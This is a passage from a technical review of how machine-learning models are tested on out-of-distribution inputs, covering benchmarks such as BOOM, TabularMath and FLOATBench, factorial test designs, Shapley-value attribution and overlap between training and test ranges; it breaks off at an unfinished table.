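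Whether a goal shift appears to do any harm can even depend on the score used. *KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) trains models on problems with at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16. One test keeps 16 items but raises the capacity to 64. Item weights run from 1 to 8 and average 4.5, so the capacity rises from about 22% of the average total weight to 89%. The item score in the table is F1, which rewards including the right items and penalizes including wrong ones. The exact score is the share of problems for which the model selects exactly the right items.

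| Model | Item score, capacity 16 | Item score, capacity 64 | Exact, capacity 16 | Exact, capacity 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses items directly | 0.889 | 0.943 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Fills in a table of smaller problems first | 0.989 | 0.785 | 90.6% | 43.8% |
| Same, with a scale-invariant network and a fixed procedure for reading the table | 0.975 | 0.957 | 89.1% | 57.8% |

At the larger capacity, the direct model's item score rose but its exact score fell. The model probably selected every item. All three training runs produced the same item score and the same exact score at capacity 64, and selecting every item would give an item score of 0.943 if the best selections contained about 89% of the items. That selection would be exactly right only when the whole list fits, which happens for roughly one random list in five.

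The other two models illustrate a different complication. Their table has a column for every capacity from 0 upwards, so raising the capacity from 16 to 64 increases it from 17 columns to 65. The list is no longer than before, but the models have to process a much larger structure. The direct model receives the capacity as a single number and has no such problem. The same goal shift is therefore partly a length shift for one design and a pure change in magnitude for another. (Each of these tests has only 64 problems, so small differences between the models mean little.)

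A simple precaution is to group results by the ratio of the target to the list's total, since an overall average could hide poor performance at some ratios. *Approximating Solutions to the Knapsack Problem using the Lagrangian Dual Framework* (2023) does this for a neural solver, sorting problems into five groups by capacity relative to total weight. The solver performed relatively poorly on the low-capacity problems.

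In other tasks, a larger goal number also shifts the output range. In coin change, for example, a larger amount usually needs more coins.

### Holding out extreme outputs

Chemists who use machine learning to search for new materials or drugs often want a molecule with better properties than any known one, so a model that is accurate only for ordinary values is of limited use to them. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this need. It covers ten molecular properties. Eight come from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules with calculated properties, and two come from a set of about 10,000 molecules that chemists have made.

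For each property, Antoniuk and colleagues divide the data as follows:

1. They estimate how common each property value is with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves together.
2. They put the molecules with the rarest values in the OOD test set. This is 10% of the molecules for QM9 and 1,000 molecules for the smaller collection.
3. They take a random 10% of QM9, or 5% of the smaller collection, from the remaining molecules as the in-distribution test.
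4. They train on the rest.

If a property's distribution has a single peak, withholding its rarest values removes both the highest and the lowest from training. If the values form two clusters, the method can also withhold values from the gap between them. Those values lie inside the training range, so a model could do well on them without predicting anything outside that range.

The benchmark tests 15 models on the ten properties. No model did well on all ten, and the best one had an average OOD error three times its in-distribution error. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of GotenNet and a random forest. GotenNet is a network that uses the three-dimensional structure of a molecule, and it had the lowest OOD error on seven of the ten properties. A random forest is a much simpler method that averages many decision trees.

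| Property | GotenNet, in-distribution | GotenNet, OOD | Random forest, in-distribution | Random forest, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy (hartree) | 0.00043 | 0.00053 | 0.00113 | 0.02303 |
| Heat capacity (cal/mol·K) | 0.197 | 0.302 | 0.375 | 3.362 |
| Gap between two electron energy levels (hartree) | 0.0088 | 0.0229 | 0.0085 | 0.0371 |
| Dipole moment (debye) | 0.319 | 2.173 | 0.674 | 2.899 |

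GotenNet's OOD error on vibrational energy is only 1.2 times its in-distribution error, so a model can sometimes predict extreme values almost as accurately as others. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, GotenNet's ratio is 6.8. The random forest's ratio for the dipole moment is only 4.3, but that model is less accurate than GotenNet on both tests.

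Withholding both tails also distorts R², the share of variation that a model's predictions explain. Suppose half the test values lie between 0 and 1 and the other half between 9 and 10. A model that predicts 0.5 for every molecule in the low group and 9.5 for every molecule in the high group has an R² above 0.99, although it can't distinguish molecules within either group. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore calculate R² separately for each tail and average the two. By this measure, GotenNet scores 0.999 on vibrational energy and 0.111 on the dipole moment.

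In plots of predicted against true values, the weaker models usually produced an S-shaped curve. Their predictions for the withheld molecules were high or low in the right direction, but flattened out near the edge of the training range. This is a failure for anyone who needs the predicted number itself, but such a model may still be useful in a search. If it ranks the most extreme molecules first, a chemist can calculate their true properties with a slower method.

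### High outputs bring their inputs with them

Antoniuk and colleagues note that their split may also change the kinds of molecule in the test set. For a fixed rule *f*, some change of this kind is unavoidable. If *p*(*x*) is the original distribution of inputs and the evaluator keeps only examples whose output is above a threshold *t*, the test inputs have the distribution

$$p(x \mid f(x)>t)=\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)>t]}{P(f(x)>t)}$$

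**1**[*f*(*x*) > *t*] equals 1 when the output is above the threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The formula removes every input whose output is at or below *t* and makes the others proportionally more common. If all training outputs are at or below *t*, no test input can have appeared in training, because the same input would have had the same output. Shifting the output range therefore always shifts the inputs too.

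The individual numbers can still be familiar, as in the earlier split by a list's total, but the model may not have seen similar combinations of them. For example, a model might learn to multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 100 ordered pairs. If an evaluator withholds the pairs with products above 50, the test set has 19 pairs, such as 6 × 9 and 10 × 10. Both numbers are at least 6 in every test pair, but in only 6 of the 81 training pairs.

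In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how far the inputs move in a large set of such tests. They turned 114 mathematics problems into small programs. Of these problems, 100 came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 14 from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. One program might calculate a price after a discount and tax. Running it on many different inputs produces a table of 2,048 rows, each containing the inputs and the exact answer. A model is given the table but not the program or the original problem.

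In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues take 128 rows from each table, sort them by answer, train on the lowest 102 and test on the highest 26. They also split the same rows at random to create an in-distribution test. For the GSM8K tables, 96.2% of the OOD test answers are higher than every training answer. A test row counts as "in range" if each of its original inputs lies between the lowest and highest training values for that input. On average, 82.3% of the test rows are in range, and in 33 of the 100 tables all of them are.

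The paper describes this as a mild shift of the inputs. That is fair for the individual numbers, but its measure covers only one column at a time. In the multiplication example, all 19 test pairs would count as in range even though they come from one corner of the grid. The 82.3% doesn't measure how many combinations of inputs were familiar.

They also compare accuracy on the two kinds of test row for methods that fit an explicit formula. An answer counts as correct if it matches the true one after rounding to the nearest whole number.

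| Method | Random split | Highest answers | Highest answers, inputs in range | Highest answers, some input out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 69.8% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 38.1% | 31.5% |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

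PySR searches for a formula that reproduces the training rows, using operations such as addition and division. It lost about 7 points when an input was out of range, and none of the formula-fitting methods lost more than 9. The last two columns average over different sets of tables (100 and 67), so part of the difference may come from the tables. The comparison is also missing for TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict from small tables. It would be most informative there, because TabPFN's accuracy fell by almost 32 points on the highest answers.

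### Why a model may fail on unseen answers

An output-tail test measures whether a model can correctly predict answers outside the range it saw in training. PySR can, since it got every test answer right in 72 of the 100 GSM8K tables. When a model fails, the score alone is not enough to identify the cause, and failures in the two benchmarks have several different causes.

XGBoost was bound to fail because the version in this test cannot output anything above the largest training answer. It combines decision trees, which sort examples into groups and give one fixed prediction for each group. Its score of 0.0% therefore doesn't show how well it captured the calculation at lower values. The random forest in the molecular benchmark has the same limitation.

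One of the molecular models, the Regression Transformer, failed because of how it writes numbers. It produces its answer one digit at a time, and on the withheld molecules it could output 00913 when the true value was 0.913. Its root-mean-square error for heat of formation was 22 in distribution and over 2.4 million out of distribution. Misplaced decimal points on some molecules can make the error this large, so the average is a poor measure of what the model had learned about chemistry.

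TabPFN has neither problem. Its predictions followed the upward trend beyond the training range, with a median R² of 0.76, but it got no test answer exactly right in 70 of the 100 tables. Increasing the sample from 128 rows to 2,048 raised its accuracy by 22.5 points on the random split but by only 0.4 points on the highest answers.

PySR could recover the rule from the same rows, so missing information cannot explain most of TabPFN's failures. Cheng and colleagues attribute them to the model's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. This is plausible, but the two methods received different inputs. PySR received only the original numbers, while TabPFN also received derived columns, such as logarithms and remainders, which brought the average GSM8K table to 45 columns. Running TabPFN on the original columns alone would show how much the extra columns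 contributed to its failures.

An average can also combine tables where a model found the rule with tables where it did not. Cheng and colleagues gave the rows to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from 2025, as text in a prompt. Across the 87 GSM8K tables with a score, it correctly answered 39.2% of the questions with the highest answers. It got every answer right in 32 of those tables and none right in 49.

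Antoniuk and colleagues tried to separate unfamiliar molecules from unfamiliar property values. They first trained Chemprop, a network that represents a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, to predict one property for every molecule in QM9. They then trained it on a second property with the extreme values withheld, so it had already seen every test molecule but not its value for that property. Pretraining on the first property improved out-of-distribution performance whenever the two properties were strongly correlated, but made it worse when the correlation was below 0.35.

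Familiarity with the molecules was therefore not enough. However, the experiment is inconclusive, because after the first stage the researchers froze the part of the network that processes the molecular graph. The network could not adjust the features it had learned for one property to suit the other, and this alone might explain why training first on an unrelated property did harm. Repeating the second stage without freezing any of the network would test that explanation.

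## Why shift one property at a time, and when is that not enough?

If a test changes two properties at once and the model fails, an evaluator can't tell which change was responsible, a problem statisticians call confounding. The obvious remedy is to shift one property at a time, but changing one property may induce a shift in another.

### Adding up a list

Suppose a model trains on lists of 8 numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, and must output their sum. The average sum is 40 and the largest possible sum is 80. Doubling either the list length or the upper limit on each number raises the average to 80 and the maximum to 160. A test that does either therefore shifts the target range as well as the property the evaluator meant to change.

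The shift in the output is large. Only 0.6% of training lists have a sum above 60, compared with 96% of the longer lists and 89% of the lists with larger values.

A sum equals the length times the average value, so doubling the length doubles the sum unless the average value changes. To keep the sums familiar, an evaluator can halve the average by using 16 numbers from 0 to 5 instead of eight from 0 to 10. To test larger values with familiar sums, they can use one number from 10 to 20 and seven small ones. For *n* numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to *b*, the standard deviation of the sum is *b*√(*n*/12).

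| Test | Numbers in the list | Range of each number | Average sum | Largest sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Ranges extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 0 to 10 | 40 | 80 | 8.2 | None |
| Longer lists | 16 | 0 to 10 | 80 | 160 | 11.5 | Length and output |
| Larger values | 8 | 0 to 20 | 80 | 160 | 16.3 | Values and output |
| Longer lists, smaller values | 16 | 0 to 5 | 40 | 80 | 5.8 | Length |
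| One large value | 8 | One from 10 to 20, seven from 0 to 7 | 39.5 | 69 | 6.1 | Values |

Three faulty programs show why the extra tests are useful. All three are perfect on the training distribution:

- One program multiplies the average of the list by 8. (A Transformer could plausibly learn this, because attention computes weighted averages.) It fails on longer lists of either kind but handles larger values correctly.
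- Another adds correctly but never outputs more than 80. It gets half of the longer lists wrong and half of the lists with larger values, but it passes both tests with familiar sums.
- The last treats every number above 10 as 10. It fails only when the list contains larger values.

An evaluator who ran only the test on longer lists could not distinguish the program that multiplies by 8 from the one that stops at 80. The next table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results on three of the tests.

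| Longer lists | Larger values | Longer lists, smaller values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The model adds correctly over the ranges tested |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | It cannot handle the extra length |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | It cannot produce large sums |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | It cannot handle individual numbers above 10 |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | It cannot handle the extra length, and may have other problems too |
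| Fail | Pass | Pass | It fails only when long lists and large sums occur together |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | It has trouble with lists that contain only small numbers |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | It has trouble with numbers above 10 and with lists of only small numbers |

These are only the simplest explanations. A model that fails the first two tests and passes the third might have two separate faults instead of one problem with large sums. The test with one large value helps distinguish these cases, because a model that passes it can handle at least one number above 10.

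The test on 16 numbers from 0 to 5 still does not isolate length completely. Only length goes outside its training range, but the lists' averages and sums are also distributed differently. A typical list in this test has an average of 2.5, whereas only 0.6% of training lists have an average of 2.5 or less. The sums also vary less than in training, so a model that ignored the list and always answered 40 would seem to improve, with its root-mean-square error falling from 8.2 in distribution to 5.8 on this test.

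A simple way to fix the second problem is to take an ordinary 8-number list, split each number in two at a random point and shuffle the result. For example, 7 might become 3 and 4. Each new list has 16 numbers but the same sum as the original, so the outputs have the same distribution as in training. The average value still halves, as it must when the length doubles and the sum stays fixed.

TabularMath's test on the highest answers and the token-insertion test in the chain-of-thought study have similar problems.

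### An early study of image properties

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when one or several properties of an image are out of range. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models to report properties such as an object's colour, size and position. The datasets contain an image for every combination of properties, so the researchers could choose exactly which images to withhold. One dataset, MPI3D, has about a million photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger.

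They trained on about 30% of each dataset, chosen in four ways:

- The random split serves as the in-distribution test.
- The composition split withholds combinations. In MPI3D, the position on each of two axes has 40 settings, and every training image has at least one of the two positions among the lowest six. The model sees all 40 settings on each axis, but never two higher settings together.
- The interpolation split withholds some values from inside the range of each property.
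- The extrapolation split withholds the highest values.

The table gives R² scores, in percent, for a convolutional network, a standard design for images. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (computer-generated rooms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow (generated faces) | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
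| dSprites (flat shapes, limited rotation) | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| MPI3D (photographs) | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

On dSprites, new combinations of values seen in training were much harder than values outside the training range. Checking each property's range separately, as TabularMath's column-by-column measure does, would not reveal these new combinations.

The extrapolation scores combine different kinds of failure. The MPI3D split withholds the highest values of five properties from training. From the number of settings, we calculate that 61% of the test images have one property out of range and 39% have two or more. To find the source of the errors, Schott and colleagues repeated the analysis on images with only one property out of range. The models usually predicted that property incorrectly, and their predictions tended to fall between the correct value and the training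 average. Their predictions of the other properties were about as accurate as on the random split, though accuracy varied much more.

This finding is encouraging, but it covers only images with one unfamiliar property. Changing one property can also affect the rest of the image. In MPI3D, for example, changing the camera height also moves other things in the image, and camera height had a particularly large effect on overall performance.

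A follow-up, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 5,000 image models and measured how familiar each test combination was using *c*, the smallest number of relevant properties that any test image shares with its closest training image. No model generalized properly at *c* = 0, where the test includes entirely unseen values, and almost every model was perfect when all the properties matched. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with *c*.

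Camposampiero and colleagues also compared two ways of withholding combinations of properties from training. The first withholds combinations of a single pair of properties and trains a new model for each pair. The second withholds combinations across all the properties at once, and accuracy was 11.6% lower on average. We can't attribute this whole difference to the harder combinations, because the second method also removes 40% of the data from training, compared with 10% for the first.

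New combinations are probably difficult partly because the properties interfere with each other when one network processes them all. On new combinations in MPI3D, a standard network got every property right in 41.6% of images. Giving each property its own network raised this to 70.8% but required several times as many parameters. Separating only the first layer raised it to 54.0% with at most 16% more parameters, and such a small increase in size is unlikely to explain a gain of 12 points.

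### Interactions and factorial designs

Two changes interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Testing each change alone can't reveal this. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly but never outputs more than 160. It passes the test on 16 numbers from 0 to 10 and the test on 8 numbers from 0 to 20, because no sum in either test exceeds 160. With 16 numbers from 0 to 20, the average sum is 160, so the program gets about half of the lists wrong.

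A factorial design tests the combinations of several changes as well as each change alone. With two lengths and two value ranges, it has four cells:

| | Numbers from 0 to 10 | Numbers from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers | 100% | 100% |
| 16 numbers | 100% | 50% |

If the two changes did not interact, the loss of accuracy from both together would equal the sum of the separate losses. The interaction measures the departure from this. If *A* is the accuracy in each cell, then

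$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{length}} - A_{\text{values}} + A_{\text{neither}}$$

For this program, *I* = 50 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −50 percentage points. Neither change causes a loss alone, so the whole loss comes from the interaction.

The size of the interaction between two changes depends on whether their effects are added or multiplied. Suppose the error rate is 2% in distribution, 4% on longer lists, 6% on larger values and 12% with both changes. Adding the separate increases gives an expected error of 8%, 4 points below the actual rate. But longer lists double the error and larger values triple it, and multiplying these effects gives exactly 12%, so there is no interaction on that scale. A report therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

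Accuracy also can't fall below 0%. If longer lists reduce accuracy from 100% to 20% and larger values reduce it to 60%, adding the losses predicts −20% when both shifts are applied together. The true accuracy must be higher than that, so exceeding the prediction isn't evidence about how the model processes the lists.

In practice, changes often arrive together. A self-driving car in a new country may meet unfamiliar roads, weather and driving habits on the same day. For *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations in image classification. They created three kinds of shift by changing the training data:

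- A property such as colour matches the correct label in training but not in the test.
- Some values of a property are rare in training.
- Some values are missing from training altogether.

They tested each shift alone and every combination of two or three, with different properties in each role, which gave 33 cases for each of five datasets. Three more datasets with natural shifts brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test sets. They evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models on these pairs. In the 165 controlled cases, every combination of the chosen properties is equally common in the test, whatever the shift, so a difference between two shifts on the same dataset can't come from one test being harder.

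Combined shifts were usually worse than single ones, with some exceptions. When one shift was much harder than the others, adding an easier one tended to make little further difference. This is an interaction, because the easier shift lowers accuracy less when added to the harder one than it does alone, though part of the effect may arise because accuracy is already near its floor. Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others, which is more encouraging than the inconsistent correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found in language models.

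A factorial design is easy to run on generated lists, because only the test data change and one trained model is enough. Three lengths and three value ranges give nine cells, and a third property with three levels would give 27. The next table shows the average sum in each cell of a design with two properties.

| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 16 numbers | 40 | 80 | 160 |
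| 32 numbers | 80 | 160 | 320 |

Three cells have an average sum of 80 but different input lengths and values. If a model's error is similar in all three and rises when the average sum reaches 160, large sums are probably the main difficulty. If the error is much higher for 32 small numbers than for 8 large ones, length is the more likely cause.

### Nine regimes of wind and waves

*FLOATBench* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a design of this kind to test models that predict the gradual damage wind and waves do to the tower of a floating wind turbine. Engineers train these models because simulating ten minutes of operation takes about one hour of processor time. The benchmark contains 19,404 simulations of three tower designs, with damage recorded at 30 heights on each tower.

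The researchers simulated 22 wind speeds, each with seven wave heights and seven wave periods per height. They trained on 18 of the wind speeds and on the inner part of the wave grid, and kept the rest for testing. They then labelled every test point as follows, once for wind and once for waves:

1. They calculated the average distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour.
2. If a test point was within half that distance of a training point, they labelled it "in-train". Otherwise, they provisionally labelled it "interpolation".
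3. They drew a boundary around the training points and relabelled test points clearly outside it as "extrapolation".

Crossing the wind labels with the wave labels gives nine regimes. The table shows what share of the test data falls in each.

| | Waves in-train | Waves interpolated | Waves extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind in-train | 15.9% | 26.3% | 36.2% |
| Wind interpolated | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
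| Wind extrapolated | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

A random split of the same size puts 86.3% of the test data in the regime where both wind and waves are in-train. The other 13.7% has in-train wind and interpolated waves, and the remaining seven regimes are empty. On the original tower, the best model's error was 1.9% under the random split and 6.3% under the split by regime. (The error here is the overall size of the mistakes relative to the size of the true values.)

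The average relative error was 6 to 20 times as high for extrapolated wind as for in-train wind, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high for extrapolated waves as for in-train waves. Even the small increase for waves may come partly from the wind, because extrapolated wind makes up 12% of the data with extrapolated waves but 9% of the data with in-train waves.

The best model also depended on the regime. Ribeiro and colleagues compared about 95 models on each tower:

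| Tower | Best model overall: its rank when wind and waves are both extrapolated | Best model when both are extrapolated: its overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23rd | 79th |
| First redesign | 11th | 73rd |
| Second redesign | 11th | 69th |

On the original tower, the best model for the doubly extrapolated regime had an error of 5.4% there, while the model with the best overall score had an error of at least 8.9%. An engineer who chose a model by its overall score would therefore have done considerably worse in the conditions that the training data did not cover. The overall score mostly measures performance in familiar wind, because 78% of the test data has in-train wind and only 5.4% is extrapolated on both axes.

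These rankings do not prove that wind and waves interact. Since wind causes most of the additional error, a model could rank first in the doubly extrapolated regime just by predicting well under extreme wind. To measure the interaction, an evaluator would apply the calculation from the two-by-two example to the four corner cells of the nine-regime table.

The benchmark also tests models on a new tower design. Models trained on the two redesigned towers had an error of at least 42% on the original tower. When the training data included the original tower, the lowest error on a redesigned one was 7% or 10%. This test changes the tower but keeps the range of weather the same, so it does not measure how accurate the models would be on a new tower in unfamiliar weather.

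### Attribution by reweighting to shared inputs

With natural data, an evaluator often can't produce the missing cells of a factorial design. A hospital, for example, can't change the age distribution of its patients while keeping everything else about them the same. Attribution methods instead start from the total drop in performance and estimate how much each change contributed.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and answers. They do so by comparing the two datasets on the kinds of input that both contain. Fries and colleagues' weighting of the tower-site records is based on a similar idea, but it adjusts only the test data, whereas this method adjusts both sides:

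1. Measure the model's average loss on held-out training data and on the test data.
2. Train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.
3. Give each training example a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the test set, and each test example a weight equal to the probability that it came from training. (If the two sets differ in size, the weights need a correction.) Inputs that are common in both sets then count most.
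4. Calculate the weighted average loss on each side.
5. Subtract the four averages in order.

Let *P* be the training distribution, *Q* the test distribution and *S* the shared inputs. *L*_P(*S*) is the loss on the shared inputs under the training relation between inputs and answers, and *L*_Q(*S*) is the loss on them under the test relation. The change in loss is then

$$L_Q(Q)-L_P(P)=\underbrace{L_P(S)-L_P(P)}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{L_Q(S)-L_P(S)}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{L_Q(Q)-L_Q(S)}_{\text{new or rarer inputs}}$$

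For example, suppose a model predicts whether people have a job. Young people make up 80% of the training data but 20% of the test data. The model's error rate for young people is 10% on both sets. For older people, it is 30% on the training data and 40% on the test data. The overall error rate therefore rises from 14% to 34%.

The weighting makes the shared group half young and half old. Its error is 20% under the training relation and 25% under the test relation. Of the 20-point increase, 6 points come from harder familiar inputs, 5 from the changed relation and 9 from inputs that are rarer in training. The split between the 6 and the 9 is partly arbitrary because it depends on how we define the shared group, so it often makes sense to combine them.

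Cai and colleagues used the method on real employment data. A model trained on West Virginia data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and the target. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

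In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or missing in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, the method attributed more of the drop to familiar but harder inputs. In this case, the researchers raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data, by giving more weight to the older people they already had.

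The method requires inputs that both datasets could produce. If every training list has 8 numbers and every test list has 16, no such inputs exist and the comparison is undefined. In an algorithmic task, the rule is also the same in both datasets, so the middle term should be zero and the method can't separate the effect of length from that of values.

The researchers do allow the comparison to use one feature, such as length, instead of the whole input. Suppose the program that stops at 160 is tested on equal numbers of 8-number and 16-number lists, all with numbers from 0 to 20. Its error is 0% on the shorter lists and 50% on the longer ones, or 25% overall. Only length 8 occurs in both training and test, so the method first compares 8-number lists with smaller and larger values and finds no change in error. It then adds the longer lists and attributes all 25 percentage points to length,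 although the program handles long lists correctly when the numbers are small.

### Attribution by Shapley values

This result depends on the order of the changes. If the comparison lengthened the lists first and raised the values second, it would blame the values. For *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) deal with this by averaging over every possible order. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here, the players are the parts of the data distribution that may have changed:

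1. Draw a causal graph that shows which variables influence which others. It divides the data distribution into separate parts, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs at a given age.
2. For each set of parts, define a mixed distribution in which those parts follow the test data and the others follow the training data.
3. Estimate the model's loss on each mixed distribution by reweighting the training examples.
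4. For each part, calculate how much the loss changes when that part switches to the test distribution, and average this over all the orders in which the parts could switch.

With two changes, the share of the loss attributed to length is

$$\text{Attr}(\text{length})=\tfrac12\big[(L_{\text{length}}-L_{\text{neither}})+(L_{\text{both}}-L_{\text{values}})\big]$$

The shares always add up to the total change, and a part that did not change gets a share of zero. A share can also be negative, since some shifts make a task easier. Two parts require four mixed distributions and ten require 1,024, so the researchers use approximations for large problems.

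The researchers demonstrated the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. To create a known shift, they removed some older patients from the training data. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%.

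The method relies on three strong assumptions: the causal graph is known and all its variables are observed, the parts can change independently, and every value in the test distribution is also possible in training.

The same data can lead to different attributions under different causal graphs. Suppose the averages of two related variables, *X* and *Y*, both rise, and a model predicts *Y* from *X*. The method attributes the whole change in loss to *X* if the graph has *X* causing *Y*, and to *Y* if it has *Y* causing *X*. It is generally impossible to tell from the data alone which graph is right.

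Most of the length and value tests described here violate the third assumption, because no reweighting of 8-number lists can produce a 16-number list. An evaluator with a generator can generate each mixed distribution directly instead of reweighting. This gives the cells of a factorial design, from which they can calculate the Shapley values.

The calculation can still hide an interaction. For the program that stops at 160, the error rates in the two-by-two design are 0%, 0%, 0% and 50%, so the Shapley values are 25 points for length and 25 for value range. They would be the same for a program with a 25% error rate under either change alone and 50% under both. The first program fails only when longer lists and larger values occur together, while the second has trouble with either. This difference is visible in the four error rates but is lost in the Shapley values.

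## What goes wrong when test ranges reuse training ranges?

An evaluator who raises the upper limit on the numbers in a list from 10 to 20 often leaves the lower limit at 0, so half of the test range lies inside the training range. This test range is inclusive because it contains the whole training range. A range from 11 to 20 would be disjoint because it shares no numbers with the training range. Both ranges give an out-of-distribution test, but some examples from the inclusive range could also have appeared in training, and a model can get those right without having learned anything about larger numbers.

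### How much of an inclusive test is familiar?

Suppose the training numbers come evenly from the range −*a* to *a*, and the test numbers from −*ca* to *ca*, where *c* is the scale factor. The training range has length 2*a* and the test range has length 2*ca*, so a single test number falls inside the training range with probability 2*a*/2*ca* = 1/*c*. If a test list has *n* numbers and the generator draws each one independently, the probabilities multiply:

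$$P(\text{all } n \text{ numbers are familiar})=\left(\frac{2a}{2ca}\right)^{n}=c^{-n}$$

With *c* = 3, a third of single numbers are familiar, but only a ninth of pairs and one in 6,561 lists of eight. Widening the range this much therefore leaves too many familiar inputs in a test on single numbers, but almost none in a test on lists of eight. In the running example, widening the range from 1–10 to 1–20 leaves one in eight lists of three numbers familiar.

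A new test list can still contain numbers from the training range. At *c* = 3, a list of eight has 2.7 such numbers on average. The answers can overlap with the training answers even more. If the task is to add the eight numbers, training sums can reach 8*a* in either direction, and about 90% of the test sums fall within those limits.

The formula fails when the numbers in a list depend on each other. Some generators first pick two random bounds for each list and then draw every number from between them. Both bounds fall inside the training range with probability 1/*c*², and the entire list is then familiar, however long it is. Some lists with wider bounds also contain only familiar numbers by chance. The table gives the share of entirely familiar lists at *c* = 3 for both kinds of generator.

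| Numbers in the list | Independent draws | Shared random bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 0.015% | 14.8% |

With shared bounds, the overlap is at least 11.1% for lists of any length. Back de Luca and colleagues' rejection step, which discards a pair of bounds when both lie inside the training range, would lower the 14.8% to about 4%.

### What do familiar cases do to an average?

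Let *p* be the share of familiar test cases. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on familiar cases and the accuracy on new ones, and we can solve it for the second:

$$A_{\text{new}}=\frac{A_{\text{all}}-p\,A_{\text{familiar}}}{1-p}$$

If 30% of the test cases are familiar and the model solves all of them, an overall accuracy of 40% means it solves only 10 of every 70 new cases, or about 14%. An overall accuracy of 30% would mean it solves none of the new cases.

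The average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model solves 60% of the familiar cases and 30% of the new ones. Its overall accuracy is 39%, one percentage point below the first model's, although it solves twice as many of the new cases.

Overlap can even make an abrupt failure look like a gradual decline. If a model handles single numbers perfectly inside the training range and always fails outside it, its accuracy on an inclusive test is 1/*c*, which is 50% at *c* = 2, 33% at *c* = 3 and 10% at *c* = 10. The curve falls gradually because the share of test cases inside the training range shrinks as *c* grows, although the model fails completely at the edge of that range.

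Errors without an upper limit are harder to hide. Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020), in *iNALU*, trained a network module designed for arithmetic to add numbers. After ten passes through the data, its mean squared error was 0.0006 inside the training range and about 4.5 × 10¹¹ outside it. If half of the test cases had been familiar, the average would have been about 2.2 × 10¹¹, which is still an obvious failure. But an average would have hidden what happened next. Five more passes reduced the error inside the range to 0.00008 and raised the error outside it to about 8.8 × 10¹⁴. (When the researchers instead added a penalty that pushed the module's weights towards whole numbers, both errors became negligible.)

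### One task with three sets of ranges

Modules of this kind go back to the neural arithmetic logic unit, which Trask and colleagues introduced in 2018. In one of their tasks, a network receives a long list of numbers, adds up two parts of it, and combines the two sums by an operation such as multiplication. Later researchers used this task to compare new modules with the original, but they filled in the details differently because the 2018 paper left out much of the setup.

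Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, surveyed the results and concluded that scores from different papers were not directly comparable. One reason is the choice of ranges. The ranges in the next table come from *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020), *Neural Power Units* (Heim, Pevný and Šmídl, 2020) and the iNALU paper. We calculated the last column.

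| Paper and task | Training range | Test range | Single test values inside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
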